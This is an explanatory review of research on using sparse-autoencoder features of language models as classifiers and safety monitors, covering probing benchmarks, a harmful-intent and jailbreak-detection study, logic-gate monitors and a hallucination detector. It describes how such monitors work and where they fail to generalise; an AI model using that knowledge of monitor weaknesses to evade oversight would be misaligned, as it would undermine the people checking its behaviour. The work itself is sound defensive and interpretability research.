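Anthropic's bioweapons classifier covered a single task, and its pooled baseline was arguably weak. Testing whether features generally make better inputs than raw activations requires many tasks and stronger baselines. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, ICML 2025) provided both.

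The researchers expected features to help most when examples were few or labels were unreliable. A raw-activation probe has thousands of weights, so it can easily fit chance patterns in such data. A classifier given only a handful of meaningful features has fewer ways to do so. Converting activations into features loses some information, but the researchers hoped the simpler inputs would more than compensate.

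### The tasks and the classifiers

All 113 tasks are yes-or-no questions about a text, such as whether a name belongs to a basketball player, whether a tweet is happy, or whether a headline ran on the front page. The texts range from 5 to 1,024 tokens. Most of the experiments use Gemma-2-9B, an open Google model, and Google's public Gemma Scope dictionaries, which have 16,000, 131,000 or 1 million features. Except in one later experiment, every classifier gets only the activations at the text's last token.

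Kantamneni and colleagues didn't train on the whole dictionary. For each feature j, they calculated how far its average activation differs between the two classes:

dⱼ = |average of cⱼ over "yes" texts − average of cⱼ over "no" texts|

They kept the k features whose averages differed most between the two classes and fitted a logistic regression to those. With k = 16 a person can still read the whole classifier, while k = 128 gives better accuracy. The rule for choosing features is simple, but it ignores how much a feature varies within each class. A feature that averages 40 in one class and 37 in the other ranks above one that averages 2 and 0, even if the second separates the classes perfectly and the first barely separates them.

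The raw activations had five methods on their side:

- logistic regression
- logistic regression on a few principal components, the directions in which the activations vary most
- nearest neighbours, which copies the labels of the most similar training texts
- XGBoost, which adds up many small decision trees
- a small neural network

### The quiver of arrows

With so many methods and tasks, feature classifiers are bound to beat ordinary probes on some tasks. If a researcher trains dozens of feature classifiers and reports the one with the best test score, some of its lead will be luck. A practitioner can't choose a classifier by its test score, because the test data represent texts that don't exist yet.

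Kantamneni and colleagues therefore treat the methods as arrows in a quiver. The practitioner picks the arrow with the highest AUC on validation data, which are examples held back from training, and the researchers record that arrow's AUC on the test data. They do this once with the five baselines and once with feature classifiers added. The difference between the two test scores is what the features are worth. Here is an invented task:

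| Method | Validation AUC | Test AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression on raw activations | 0.91 | 0.90 |
| Nearest neighbours on raw activations | 0.84 | 0.85 |
| Feature classifier, k = 16 | 0.88 | 0.87 |
| Feature classifier, k = 128 | 0.92 | 0.89 |

Without features, the practitioner picks logistic regression and gets 0.90. When feature classifiers are also available, the practitioner picks the 128-feature classifier and gets 0.89, so the extra option lowers the score by 0.01.

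The example also shows why the test slightly disadvantages features: each additional classifier has another chance to look good on the validation data by luck. Kantamneni and colleagues acknowledge this, but they also compared the best feature classifier with the best baseline directly, and the features still did worse. The choice of layer also disadvantages features, because the researchers used layer 20 throughout, where the baselines did best, and some concepts may have cleaner features at another layer. However, the researchers gave features an advantage by using test scores from the standard tasks to decide which dictionaries and values of k to keep.

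### Results by condition

| Condition | What varied | Result for features |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | nothing (up to 1,024 examples, balanced classes) | picked on 14 of 113 tasks, slight average loss |
| Scarce data | 2 to 1,024 training examples | no average gain |
| Class imbalance | 5% to 95% of examples are "yes" | no average gain |
| Label noise | up to half of the training labels flipped | no average gain |
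| Shifted data | 8 tasks with a different kind of test text | often worse than logistic regression |

Under standard conditions, the practitioner picks the same baseline in both rounds on 99 of the 113 tasks, so the slight loss comes entirely from the other 14, where a feature classifier scored best on the validation data.

Nobody expected features to win with plenty of clean data, but a small set of meaningful inputs should have helped when data was scarce, so the scarce-data result is more damaging. The practitioner often picked a feature classifier when examples were scarce, but this is little evidence that features were better, because several methods had perfect validation scores with so few examples and the researchers broke ties in favour of features.

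The quiver doesn't work for noisy labels or shifted data, because the validation set no longer resembles the test set. The researchers therefore compared one feature classifier with logistic regression in those two conditions. They found that features had no advantage at any level of label noise.

The results on Llama-3.1-8B, an open Meta model, were much the same. Features did clearly better on a few tasks, but not on average. The researchers didn't repeat the shifted-data test on that model.

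### "Living room" in French

The shifted data include three tasks in which the researchers changed the language, three with altered names or with cartoon characters in place of historical figures, and two existing "extreme" versions of grammar and logic tests. One of the language tasks is to detect whether a text contains the phrase "living room", with training texts in English and shifted test texts in French.

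Because features can be labeled, the researchers could investigate why the classifier failed. They took the eight features that differed most between the classes and had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write a label for each. OpenAI's o1 then ranked the labels by relevance to the task. It was told to rank features low if they looked like accidents of the training data, and it was not given the scores below.

| o1's rank | Feature label, shortened | AUC, English | AUC, French |
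|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | living rooms or parlours | 1.00 | 0.64 |
| 2 | indoor places, times of day | 0.87 | 0.62 |
| 3 | rooms and enclosed spaces | 0.69 | 0.47 |
| 4 | locations within a house | 0.75 | 0.62 |
| 5 | places and attractions, travel | 0.67 | 0.45 |
| 6 | numbers, dates, measurements | 0.75 | 0.54 |
| 7 | computer and engineering terms | 0.92 | 0.45 |
| 8 | laboratory materials and equipment | 0.73 | 0.65 |

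The ranking looks sensible. If irrelevant features had caused the failure, removing them, starting with the lowest-ranked, should have repaired the classifier. Going from all eight features to the living-room feature alone raised the French AUC by only 0.024, to 0.64. The same pruning added 0.052 on a task about whether a passage answers a question. On a third task, recognising politicians, the AUC changed by 0.077. The researchers describe this as an increase, but it must have been a loss, since they conclude that the task needs all eight features and count only two successes. If so, the three changes sum to −0.001.

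The trouble was with the good feature. When the researchers translated "living room" into 15 languages, the feature was more active on the English phrase than on any translation, and it didn't respond to the French one at all. Its label, "mentions of living rooms or parlors", is therefore wrong in a way that no English test could reveal. The feature responds to English mentions of living rooms. In the terms used earlier, it fails on semantic faithfulness, and anyone who trusted the name would have expected the classifier to work in France. (Feature absorption, in which a more specific feature takes over some of the cases that a general one should cover, is another possible cause of poor transfer.)

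Oddly, the feature in the last row of the table, which o1 ranked least relevant based on its name (laboratory equipment), had the best score in French. Kantamneni and colleagues didn't pursue this, but suggest that either the labels need improvement or the French test set contains a cue of its own.

### Faulty labels and accidental cues

Features did better at exposing problems in the data. CoLA is a standard collection of sentences that linguists have labeled grammatical or ungrammatical. One feature from the largest dictionary is active on ungrammatical text and separates the two classes with an AUC of 0.76. Many of its apparent errors are sentences that CoLA mislabels. For example, it is active on "He will can go" and "An example of these substances be tobacco", both labeled grammatical in CoLA.

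To estimate how common such errors are, the researchers had three language models vote on 1,000 sentences. The majority vote differed from CoLA's label on 25% of them, compared with 13% in an earlier check by native speakers. The 25% figure is probably too high, since the vote also rejected "Gilgamesh wanted to seduce Ishtar, and seduce Ishtar he did", which is good English.

Logistic regression on raw activations revealed the same problem. Although trained on the faulty labels, it also flagged the tobacco sentence, along with "Susan hopes herself to sleep". So features weren't needed to notice the bad labels, but the classifiers that used features were less affected by those labels. On the sentences where the vote contradicted CoLA, the single feature agreed with the vote most often, followed by the 128-feature classifier, with logistic regression well behind.

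This is the study's most encouraging result for features, but it comes with more errors on the undisputed sentences. All three classifiers were about 75% accurate on the full set, roughly the same as the original labels. For example, if the single feature was right on half of the disputed sentences, it was right on only about 83% of the undisputed ones. It avoids the labels' mistakes partly because it is too simple to fit the labels well.

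Another task is to classify whether a person or ChatGPT wrote a text. A single feature reached an AUC of 0.82, and the researchers saw that it responded mostly to full stops. They checked the last character of each text and found that the ChatGPT texts more often ended in a full stop and the human ones in a space. A raw-activation probe led them to the same finding, because it scored highest on punctuation when they ran it on 2.8 million tokens of unrelated text.

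Reading the probe this way takes more effort than reading features, because someone has to collect the tokens, while public tools let people browse a feature's examples. It also reveals only the strongest cue. If a probe relies mainly on the topic and a little on the final full stop, its top tokens will be about the topic, whereas a feature classifier lists both cues separately.

### Pooling and the attention baseline

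All of these classifiers used only the last token. Kantamneni and colleagues also tried Bricken and colleagues' maximum pooling, with k = 128, on a random sample of their datasets. Last-token features outperformed last-token baselines on 2.2% of the datasets, and pooled features outperformed the same baselines on 19.6%.

That looks like a success for features, but the pooled features had access to every token and the baselines to only one. A fair opponent also needs a way to read the whole text. Taking the maximum of each raw entry works poorly, so the researchers trained a probe that learns which tokens matter. It has two weight vectors, q and v. For each token t with activation vector xₜ, it computes a relevance xₜ·q and a score xₜ·v:

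aₜ = exp(xₜ·q) / Σ exp(xᵢ·q)

s = Σ aₜ(xₜ·v)

The weights aₜ add up to 1, so the output s is a weighted average of the token scores, with more weight on relevant tokens. Suppose one of four tokens is "tuberculosis", with a relevance of 3 and a score of 2, and the other three each have a relevance of 0 and a score of −0.5. The weight of "tuberculosis" is then 0.87, and the output is about 1.7. A plain average of the four scores would be about 0.1.

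With this attention-pooled probe among the baselines, the features' win rate fell to 8.7%. More than half of the apparent advantage had come from comparing a method that reads the whole text with methods that read the last token. (The three percentages match 1, 9 and 4 wins out of 46 datasets, although the paper gives the sample as 60. If that is where they come from, a few datasets either way would change the picture.)

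The tradeoff is that the probe is somewhat less readable. Unlike a last-token probe, it has weights aₜ that show which tokens it relied on, but they don't show what information it used from those tokens.

### Google DeepMind's harmful-intent test

Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2025), of Google DeepMind's interpretability team, examined a similar question in informal research notes published that March. They closely studied one safety-relevant task, in which a classifier had to recognise prompts where the user wants help with something harmful. Some of these prompts contained a jailbreak, which is wording meant to get around a model's refusals. A harmful prompt was still labelled harmful if the jailbreak worked and the model complied.

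The training set combined harmful requests from HarmBench, a public test collection, with ordinary instructions from the Alpaca dataset. To make the task harder, the team added jailbreaks to some harmful prompts. They also wrapped some requests in harmless instructions, such as asking how many words a request contains, so that the text looked dangerous but the user's aim was innocent. The out-of-distribution set used other sources, including prompts that models often refuse by mistake, and added two new jailbreaks and two new harmless wrappers (putting the text in capitals and finding synonyms). The training set had 4,046 examples, the validation set 1,014 and the out-of-distribution set 3,850.

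The team used the chat version of Gemma 2 9B, again at layer 20. They had expected the linear probe to do better on familiar data, since training fits it to the labels directly. On new data they had expected features to do better, because a single feature or a small group would capture the main concept and leave out accidental cues.

| Classifier | Familiar data | New sources and jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|
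| Linear probe on raw activations | nearly perfect | nearly perfect |
| Best single feature, original dictionaries | below the probe | below the probe |
| Best single feature, chat-tuned dictionaries | better, still below | close in some cases |
| Small groups of features (5 to 50) | nearly perfect | small gap, worse transfer than the probe |

The last row contradicts the hypothesis most directly. Classifiers using five or more features fit the training distribution almost perfectly but performed worse on new data. The linear probe had no such drop, even though it was freer to pick up accidental cues.

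Smith and colleagues suspected that the problem was their dictionaries. Google had trained the original ones on the chat model's activations, using web text formatted as user prompts and none of the model's own conversations. The team trained new dictionaries on real conversations and also fine-tuned old ones, which takes less compute. Both approaches helped, particularly for the single-feature classifiers, but neither closed the gap. Adding the classifier's own training prompts to the dictionary's training data made no clear difference.

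Part of the gap comes from information the dictionary loses when it reconstructs a vector, since a probe trained on the reconstruction did slightly worse than one trained on the original. Pooling hardly mattered here. A probe at the marker that closes the user's turn did about as well as one that took the maximum over all tokens, perhaps because the model gathers information about the request at that position.

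The features also helped to clean the data used in this comparison. In an early version, one of the best features for separating the classes responded to question marks, because only Alpaca contained questions and every harmful example was an instruction. The team found other formatting differences in the same way, such as texts that ended in brackets, and removed them before the final test. Otherwise, the linear probe, which beat the feature classifiers with near-perfect results, would presumably have learned those cues and generalised worse.

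The features may have fallen short because the model doesn't represent harmful intent as a single concept. In that case, the dictionary should have no feature for it, and the probe succeeds by combining many concepts. Or the model may represent the concept, but the dictionary failed to capture it. Smith and colleagues can't tell which explanation is correct, and the difference matters because better dictionaries would only fix the second problem.

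The team decided to give sparse autoencoders lower priority, at least in the short term, and to turn to other work, such as comparing models before and after training and studying models deliberately made deceptive. They found the probing results disheartening, but not enough on their own to justify that decision. Other groups had reported failures in steering and in removing dangerous knowledge, and the few successes seemed to involve rather contrived tasks. The team argues that if sparse autoencoders were a big step forward, it should not be so hard to find uses in which they beat simple methods. It still expects the technique to be useful for tracking down mysterious failures.

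### A study in which features won

Gallifant, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoder Features for Classifications and Transferability*, reached a much happier conclusion. They used the same Gemma Scope dictionaries on tasks such as detecting jailbreaks, unsafe instructions and toxic comments. Their feature classifiers had a macro F1 above 0.8 and beat both a word-count baseline and a probe on the last token's activations. (F1 combines the share of alarms that are right with the share of true cases caught, and macro F1 averages it over the classes.)

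Their recipe differs from that of Kantamneni and colleagues at nearly every step:

| | Kantamneni and colleagues | Gallifant and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Pooling | last token; maximum in one experiment | sum over all tokens |
| Features used | 16 or 128 | the whole dictionary |
| Feature values | graded | 1 if the sum exceeds 1, otherwise 0 |
| Strongest raw-activation baseline | attention over all tokens | last token |

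The last row probably explains much of the disagreement. Gallifant and colleagues gave their features the whole text but their raw-activation probe only one token, and they did not test an attention-pooled probe. In the other study, comparing whole-text features with a one-token probe inflated the features' win rate from 2.2% to 19.6%.

Binarisation, which turns each sum into a 1 or a 0, is harder to judge. Gallifant and colleagues found that it helped, while Kantamneni and colleagues found that it made results worse at the same threshold. But Gallifant's group binarised sums, while Kantamneni's binarised maxima. A feature with an activation of 0.1 on each of 20 tokens has a sum of 2, which counts as present, but a maximum of 0.1, which counts as absent. A binarised sum therefore depends on the length of the text, which may be useful for prediction but makes "this feature is present" a less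 clear statement than it seems.

Lamsiyah and colleagues agree that baseline construction matters, but warn that nobody has isolated the cause of every difference between the two studies. Doing so would require an experiment that keeps the model, layer, data and tuning effort the same and changes one step at a time.

The advantage is also smaller than the summary suggests. Gallifant and colleagues report 12 comparisons between features and raw activations for detecting toxic comments in several languages, covering two versions of the model, three layers, and original and translated texts. Features lead in seven, trail in four and tie in one. The largest lead is 0.014 and the average lead is less than 0.001. Elsewhere in the paper, when they vary the amount of training data, features score 0.85 to 0.90 and raw activations score 0.80 to 0.85, so the size of the advantage depends heavily on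 the set-up.

They also describe the features as transferring well between languages. These are the scores for Gemma 2 9B when the classifier learns from English comments and when it learns from comments in the test language:

| Test language | Trained on English | Trained on the same language |
|---|---|---|
| Russian | 0.888 | 0.973 |
| Spanish | 0.768 | 0.926 |
| German | 0.710 | 0.945 |
| Chinese | 0.592 | 0.856 |

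Performance holds up well in Russian, but the Chinese score of 0.592 is not much better than random guessing, which would score about 0.5 on balanced classes. Of the 20 most important features for each language, English shares about eight with Russian and only two or three with Chinese. This is consistent with the living-room feature, which stopped working in French, so the optimistic and pessimistic studies agree more on this point than their titles suggest.

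A reader of the DeepMind notes objected that a dictionary might capture the model's own concept of harm, which may not match the benchmark's. A fairer test would then be whether features predict the model's behavior. Gallifant and colleagues did something similar when they used the question, with or without a supporting passage, to predict whether a model would answer correctly. Features generally predicted this better than last-token activations did, and features from a 2-billion-parameter model predicted the 9-billion-parameter model's success about as well as that model's own features.

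An overseer who wanted to know why an answer was likely to be false, however, would learn very little from the feature names. The top features for this task include "cooking-related terms and ingredients", "contact information and email addresses" and one for women's health conditions. The model may be good at some subjects and bad at others, and these features may identify the subject, or the labels may be wrong.

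### Newer dictionaries

The dictionaries in all of these studies date from 2024, so better ones might have changed the result. Kantamneni and colleagues tested eight designs published between October 2023 and December 2024 and found a slight improvement in newer designs, too small to distinguish from chance.

Two reruns from 2026 gave similar results. *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (2026) repeats the probing task on eight datasets and reports an average accuracy of 92.21% for both features and raw activations. It also tests a slower way of computing features, which searches separately for the few directions that best rebuild each vector, whereas a normal encoder calculates all activations in one step. The slower method raised average accuracy to 92.38% and beat the raw-activation probe on six of the eight datasets. This lead of 0.17 points is encouraging at most, because it is about as large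 as the stated uncertainty of the probe's score (0.16). It does suggest that part of the shortfall comes from the encoder rather than the dictionary.

*Shaped SAEs* (October 2026) returns to the full 113 datasets with a new type of dictionary. Its features clearly beat those of older dictionaries on SAEBench, a common set of tests for sparse autoencoders, but only marginally on the 113 datasets.

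### Is accuracy the wrong test?

Even given these results, a defender of feature classifiers could argue that people build them to be readable, rather than to get the highest AUC. A classifier that a person can read may be worth using if it performs almost as well as a raw-activation probe.

The price does seem low on familiar data, where the 2026 rerun found a tie and DeepMind's small groups of features came close to perfect. What the buyer gets depends on the names. Kantamneni and colleagues looked for the single best feature on each task and had GPT-4o label it. Here are some of the cases they picked out as interesting, so the mix is not typical:

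| Task | Label of the best feature | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Is this news story fake? | conspiracy theories and secretive organisations | 0.97 |
| Is this place in Italy? | names of researchers and scientific authors | 0.99 |
| Is this headline from the Obama years? | strings of numbers, mathematical notation | 0.78 |
| Is this news item on a given topic? (three tasks) | mathematical or programming notation | 0.99 |

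The fake-news feature is a good example of a readable classifier. It works, its name makes sense, and a reader can see that it will miss fake news about football transfers. In the Italian case, the feature works but its label is wrong. On the news topics, the researchers concluded that the feature was detecting the length of the text, so the label is wrong and the classifier is also bad. A reader who sees only the names can tell that something is wrong in both cases, but not which feature is safe to use.

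Marks, an interpretability researcher who commented on the DeepMind notes, makes a stronger version of the reply. He argues that even a perfect dictionary might not produce classifiers that generalise better, so these experiments don't measure how good dictionaries are. In his view, a linear probe used purely as a classifier isn't an interpretability method, and in a fair test, a person would use the features' names to decide which ones to keep. A member of the DeepMind team replied that coming close to the ordinary probes' performance would have been enough, and that the size of the gap suggests the dictionaries don't contain the right concepts.

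Marks is right that automatic feature selection ignores the features' names. But the pruning experiment did use them, with o1 in place of the person, and it produced no gain on average. Three tasks are far too few to settle the question, and a person who read the examples as well as the names might have done better. Still, the experiment is the closest either study comes to his test, and it doesn't support the idea that one can tell from names alone which features will still work on new data.

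### Detecting known concepts and discovering unknown ones

Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025) defend sparse autoencoders differently in *Position*. They point out that every large negative result comes from a task in which someone names the concept in advance, such as detecting basketball players or making a model more sycophantic. Sparse autoencoders do well when the task is to find the concept. For example, a newspaper might ask what makes people click on a headline, without knowing whether to look at topic, tone or grammar. A dictionary trained on headlines offers candidates such as "protests or actions of dissent" and "how to" instructions, and a simple regression shows which of them go with more clicks. A raw-activation probe might predict clicks just as well, but it wouldn't produce a list of candidate concepts.

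They also attribute the weak detection results to information that the features leave out. This is a good reason to expect a small loss, but it doesn't prove that linear probes must perform better. An encoder sets weak activations to zero, which no linear probe can do, so a weighted sum of features can express some decisions that a weighted sum of raw entries can't.

The experiments above fit the distinction between detection and discovery fairly well. Nobody at DeepMind had thought to look for question marks, and the team doubts it would have noticed the problem with linear probes alone. But Kantamneni and colleagues found the full-stop cue with an ordinary probe once they knew how to look. Neither team measured how many flaws an analyst finds in a day with each method, which would help someone choose between them. Methods that need no access to a model's activations may also be good at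 discovery. Marks mentions that plain semantic search worked well in an exercise where researchers had to uncover a model's hidden flaw.

Accurate labels also matter more in discovery than in detection. A wrong label doesn't change the AUC, and the Italian feature finds Italian places whatever its label. But in discovery the label is itself the finding, so a geographer who asked what sets these places apart and trusted the label would wrongly report that they are named after scientists.

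Peng and colleagues note that a language model can test a label on a sample of texts, which would catch this. A label about scientific authors would fail on a list of Italian towns. But if a label passes, the language model can use it to sort new texts directly, and the feature that suggested the label is then needed only to avoid running a language model on every text.

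## Monitors whose whole decision rule can be read

Anthropic's smallest decision tree replaced a long weighted sum with a few yes-or-no questions, but lost some accuracy. Spanioli and David (2026) extend this idea in *GATEWATCH*, where each monitor is a short logical formula, such as "A or B, and not C", that uses about four SAE features on average. They built the monitors for Gemma-2-9B with Google's public dictionaries and tested them on 24 of the 113 tasks from the previous section.

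### From activations to yes-or-no values

Logic gates need yes-or-no inputs, so GateWatch ignores how strong an activation is. A feature "fires" at a token if its activation exceeds a threshold that comes with the dictionary. GateWatch then records three values for each feature:

- LAST: does it fire at the final token?
- ANY: does it fire at any token?
- COUNT2: does it fire at two or more tokens?

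The model has 42 layers, each with a dictionary of about 16,000 features, which gives roughly two million yes-or-no values per text. GateWatch ranks them by how differently they behave in the two classes:

r = |share of "yes" in positive texts − share of "yes" in negative texts|

If a value is "yes" for 60% of spam messages and 15% of other messages, r is 0.45. GateWatch keeps only the highest-ranked values. Spanioli and David acknowledge that ranking values one at a time can miss combinations, such as two features that don't help individually but determine the classification when used together.

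### Turning a classifier into a circuit

One of GateWatch's three construction methods uses logic synthesis software from chip design. The software turns a description of a calculation into a compact network of logic gates that gives the same results. It uses fewer gates when part of the calculation is fixed. For example, a circuit that only multiplies by five doesn't need a general multiplier. A trained classifier's weights are also fixed, so the software can build them into the gates.

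GateWatch first trains a logistic regression on the selected yes-or-no values, then multiplies its weights by a common factor and rounds them to whole numbers. Suppose this gives the following invented spam classifier:

score = −12 + 21·offer + 19·loan − 26·name

Here "offer" and "loan" are 1 if the message mentions such a thing anywhere, "name" is 1 if the last token addresses someone personally, and the classifier flags a message if the score is at least zero. Three inputs allow eight cases:

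| Offer | Loan | Name at end | Score | Full circuit | Pruned circuit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | −12 | pass | pass |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 9 | flag | flag |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 7 | flag | flag |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 28 | flag | flag |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | −38 | pass | pass |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | −17 | pass | pass |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | −19 | pass | pass |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | flag | pass |

The weights turn out to mean "flag the message if at least two of these hold: it mentions an offer, it mentions a loan, it does not end with a name". This takes four gates:

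(offer AND loan) OR ((offer OR loan) AND NOT name)

(GateWatch doesn't count NOT as a gate.) To shrink the circuit, GateWatch tries replacing each gate's output with a constant 0, a constant 1 or one of the gate's own inputs, and checks how much accuracy each replacement costs on validation data. It applies the least harmful replacements, runs the synthesis software again to remove gates that no longer do anything, and repeats this until the circuit fits the budget. In the example, replacing "offer AND loan" with 0 leaves two gates:

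(offer OR loan) AND NOT name

Only the last row of the table changes. If few messages in the validation data mention an offer, mention a loan, and end with a name, accuracy barely drops.

Spanioli and David illustrate the rule with two messages. In "Get your free prize", the offer feature fires at "free" and "prize", there is no mention of a loan, and the last token isn't a name, so the rule flags the message. "Thanks, John" mentions neither an offer nor a loan and ends with a name, so it passes. False alarms are also easy to predict. For example, the question "Is there a prize for second place?" could activate the offer feature and get flagged.

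Logic synthesis reproduces the rounded classifier exactly, but the resulting circuits are too large for a person to read. Before pruning, they averaged 6,157 gates, and the largest had 12,383. Pruning makes a circuit readable but changes its decisions, so the short rule is a new classifier rather than an explanation of the original. When Spanioli and David restricted the inputs to the last token at layer 20, cutting the circuits to at most five gates lowered mean accuracy from 79.2% to 71.0%.

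The pruning also uses only 100 validation examples per task, so a single example changes the measured accuracy by one percentage point. Luck therefore partly determines which gates survive, and a different sample could produce a rule with different feature names.

GateWatch's other two methods build small circuits directly. One searches through many formulas, and the other trains a network whose units gradually turn into particular logic gates. The search was the most accurate method on average. Unless stated otherwise, the results below are for its circuits with at most five gates.

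### Reading a finished rule

One of the published circuits sorts support tickets into IT and HR tickets with a single OR gate. A ticket goes to HR if either of two features, one from layer 9 and the other from layer 41, fires at its last token, and to IT otherwise. The layer-9 feature is labeled "instances of employment discrimination and related legal terms". Suppose an employee writes, "I was passed over for promotion because of my age." If the layer-9 feature fires at the final full stop, the gate outputs 1 and the ticket goes to HR.

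This rule, from the gate-training method, was right on 72.7% of tickets. The best of five raw-activation methods scored 70.8%, and a classifier over all layer 20 features scored 62.0%. Reading the rule reveals one likely weakness. An ordinary question about holiday pay doesn't involve discrimination, so it will probably reach HR only if the second feature fires.

Even an accurate label for the feature doesn't describe when this input is 1, because the label describes texts that activate the feature at any token, while the rule uses only the last token, which may be a full stop or the word "Thanks".

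With other rules, a person can follow every step but can't tell from the labels why they work. The circuit for judging whether a sentence is grammatical has three inputs, including one with a label about growth, financial performance and scientific findings and another with a label about legal terms and evidence. The circuit scored 80.0%, slightly above the best raw-activation method's 79.5%. Another circuit judges whether a passage answers a question, using features with labels about intellectual property, social activism, crisis terminology, technological processes and punctuation.

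An auditor can check every possible case of a short formula. A circuit with four inputs has only 16 cases, and going through them shows exactly which combinations raise an alarm. A circuit of five two-input gates can use at most six different inputs, which gives at most 64 cases. A weighted sum of 128 yes-or-no features has 2^128 cases, too many for anyone to list.

But the label on each input may be wrong, and each input is still computed by applying 3,584 unlabelled weights to activations from as deep as the last of the 42 layers. Spanioli and David acknowledge that they haven't tested whether people understand these rules better than the largest weights of a linear probe.

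### Accuracy and running cost

The headline result is that the circuits come within 1.2 points of a classifier over all 16,384 features of layer 20, but the two don't have access to the same activations:

| Monitor | What it reads | Mean accuracy, 24 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe on raw activations | layer 20, last token | 83.8% |
| Classifier over all features of the layer | layer 20, last token | 81.7% |
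| GateWatch | layer 20, last token | 74.0% |
| GateWatch | all 42 layers, last token | 78.5% |
| GateWatch | all 42 layers, all tokens | 80.5% |

When both have access to the same layers and tokens, GateWatch is 7.6 points behind the larger feature classifier. Reading the whole text at every layer closes most of that gap, but the circuits are still 3.3 points behind a linear probe that reads one token at one layer. Spanioli and David didn't train linear probes on all layers and tokens for comparison. Earlier tests with an attention-pooled probe suggest that wider access would also improve probes on raw activations.

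The averages obscure a difference between types of task. On 13 tasks that depend on what a text mentions or expresses, such as spam or sentiment, the circuits beat the larger feature classifier by 2.6 points. On 11 tasks that require relating two statements or reasoning about them, they trail it by 5.6 points. A yes-or-no value can easily represent whether a text mentions a prize, but it may be less suited to representing whether one sentence follows from another.

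One of the circuits' ten wins over the larger feature classifier also means very little. In the test set for detecting AI-generated text, 98.8% of the examples belong to one class. GateWatch scored 98.84% there, about what it would have scored by always choosing that class.

GateWatch runs with little overhead because it computes only the features its rules need, shares them between monitors and looks up each verdict in a small table. With 1,000 monitors reading all layers and tokens, the language model kept 97% of its normal throughput, and the slowest 1% of decoding steps took 5.5% longer at a moderate load. Most of these monitors were synthetic copies with randomly chosen features, which is fine for measuring speed. Feature classifiers that each had hundreds of inputs reduced throughput to 66%.

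Linear probes that read all layers and the average over all tokens also did well, keeping 96% of throughput, but their weights needed ten times as much memory. Ordinary linear probes at layer 20 alone were slightly faster than GateWatch and smaller, with 1,000 of them taking 6.8 MiB compared with GateWatch's 26 MiB. The sizes reported for a linear probe are inconsistent, however. It takes up about 7 KiB in the serving test, whereas the accuracy comparison lists it at 112.6 KiB, about four times the size of a circuit. The linear probe is therefore the better choice for an operator who wants a small, fast and accurate monitor and doesn't need to read its rule.

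### What any rule over the chosen features could achieve

The circuits' logical form barely reduces accuracy. Spanioli and David gave the inputs of each finished circuit to logistic regression, boosted trees, a small neural network and a decision tree. These averaged 80.4% to 80.6%, compared with 80.5% for the circuits. More elaborate rules barely help because the selected inputs don't contain enough information.

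This limit can be calculated. Suppose that 100 tweets all produce the pattern 0101, and that 30 of them are sad and 70 are not. Any rule over these four values has to give all 100 tweets the same answer, so it gets at most 70 right. Adding up the larger class for every pattern p gives a ceiling for all possible rules:

highest accuracy = (1/N) Σ max(n₀(p), n₁(p))

n₀ and n₁ are the numbers of negative and positive examples with that pattern, and N is the total number of examples. In the sad-tweet task, 95% of examples shared their pattern with at least one example of the opposite class when each tweet had eight values, compared with 0.2% when each had 128.

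With 128 values, almost every tweet has its own pattern, so a rule could reach nearly 100% by memorising the data. But only 7% of the test tweets had a pattern that occurred in training, so this high ceiling doesn't make 128 values a better choice. The ceiling is most informative for rules with few inputs, which are also the ones that people can read.

Li and Shen (2026), in *Decision Sufficiency of Learned Representation Interfaces for Safe Generative Control*, extend this reasoning to decisions with more than two options. They study a controller that reads a few on/off SAE features and decides whether a language model should ask for clarification, decline or assist. Every response receives a loss between 0 and 1, based on its safety and quality. In one of their examples, two requests come under the same policy and activate neither of the controller's two features:

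| Request | Ask | Decline | Assist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arrange an accessible meeting and a referral | 0.350 | 0.525 | 0.000 |
| Fabricate supporting documents | 0.500 | 0.100 | 0.800 |
| Average | 0.425 | 0.3125 | 0.400 |

A controller that could tell the requests apart would assist with the first and decline the second, for an average loss of 0.05. One that sees only the two features has to treat them alike, and the best it can do is decline both, for a loss of 0.3125. No amount of training or cleverer logic can reduce this, because the input is identical. (Li and Shen picked this pair after looking at the data, so it illustrates the problem but doesn't show how common it is.)

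They split a controller's excess loss, compared with the best choice given full information, into three parts. The first is the loss that even the best possible rule over the features would have. The second comes from allowing only rules based on weighted sums, and the third from imperfect training. Here are the results for 96 synthetic situations with Qwen2.5, a small open model:

| Source of excess loss | 2 features, layer 17 | 16 features, layer 19 |
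|---|---|---|
| Information missing from the features | 0.156 | 0.060 |
| Restriction to weighted sums | 0.036 | 0.047 |
| Imperfect training | 0.011 | 0.022 |

With two features, missing information accounts for about three quarters of the excess. With 16, the form of the rule matters nearly as much, and letting pairs of features interact cuts its share of the excess from 0.047 to 0.007. This is a good argument for logic gates, which can express such interactions, but no rule can remove the 0.060 due to missing information.

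Giving the controller the policy text as well doesn't solve the problem. On 96 situations rated by people, with a different model, the best possible rule over two features and the policy text still lost 0.117 more than the best rule with full information would, or 0.108 more with a second dictionary. The raters scored one recorded response per option, so these limits apply to the recorded data, not to every future conversation. They also apply only to the features Li and Shen selected by ranking them one at a time, as GateWatch does. A better selection could reduce the loss.

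### A detector with graded rules

On/off values discard information such as activation strength. *Toward Faithful Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Sparse Autoencoders* (Xiong, He and colleagues, 2025) describes RAGLens, a detector that keeps activation strength. RAGLens looks for hallucinations in retrieval-augmented generation, where a language model answers from documents supplied with the question. Hallucinations here are statements that contradict the documents or go beyond them.

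RAGLens takes each feature's maximum activation over the answer. It then keeps the 1,000 features with the highest mutual information with the hallucination label, which it estimates by sorting each feature's values into 50 bins. This improves on comparing class averages, because a feature doesn't rank highly just for having large values. The selected features then enter an additive model:

score = β₀ + f₁(z₁) + f₂(z₂) + … + f₁₀₀₀(z₁₀₀₀)

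In a linear head, each f would be a straight line. Here it is a curve learned from the data, which might stay flat at low activations and then rise steeply. A person can plot the curve for any feature to see how much each activation adds to the score, and can break any single verdict down into these contributions. But 1,000 curves of up to 32 steps each contain as many as 32,000 numbers, so nobody is going to read the whole rule.

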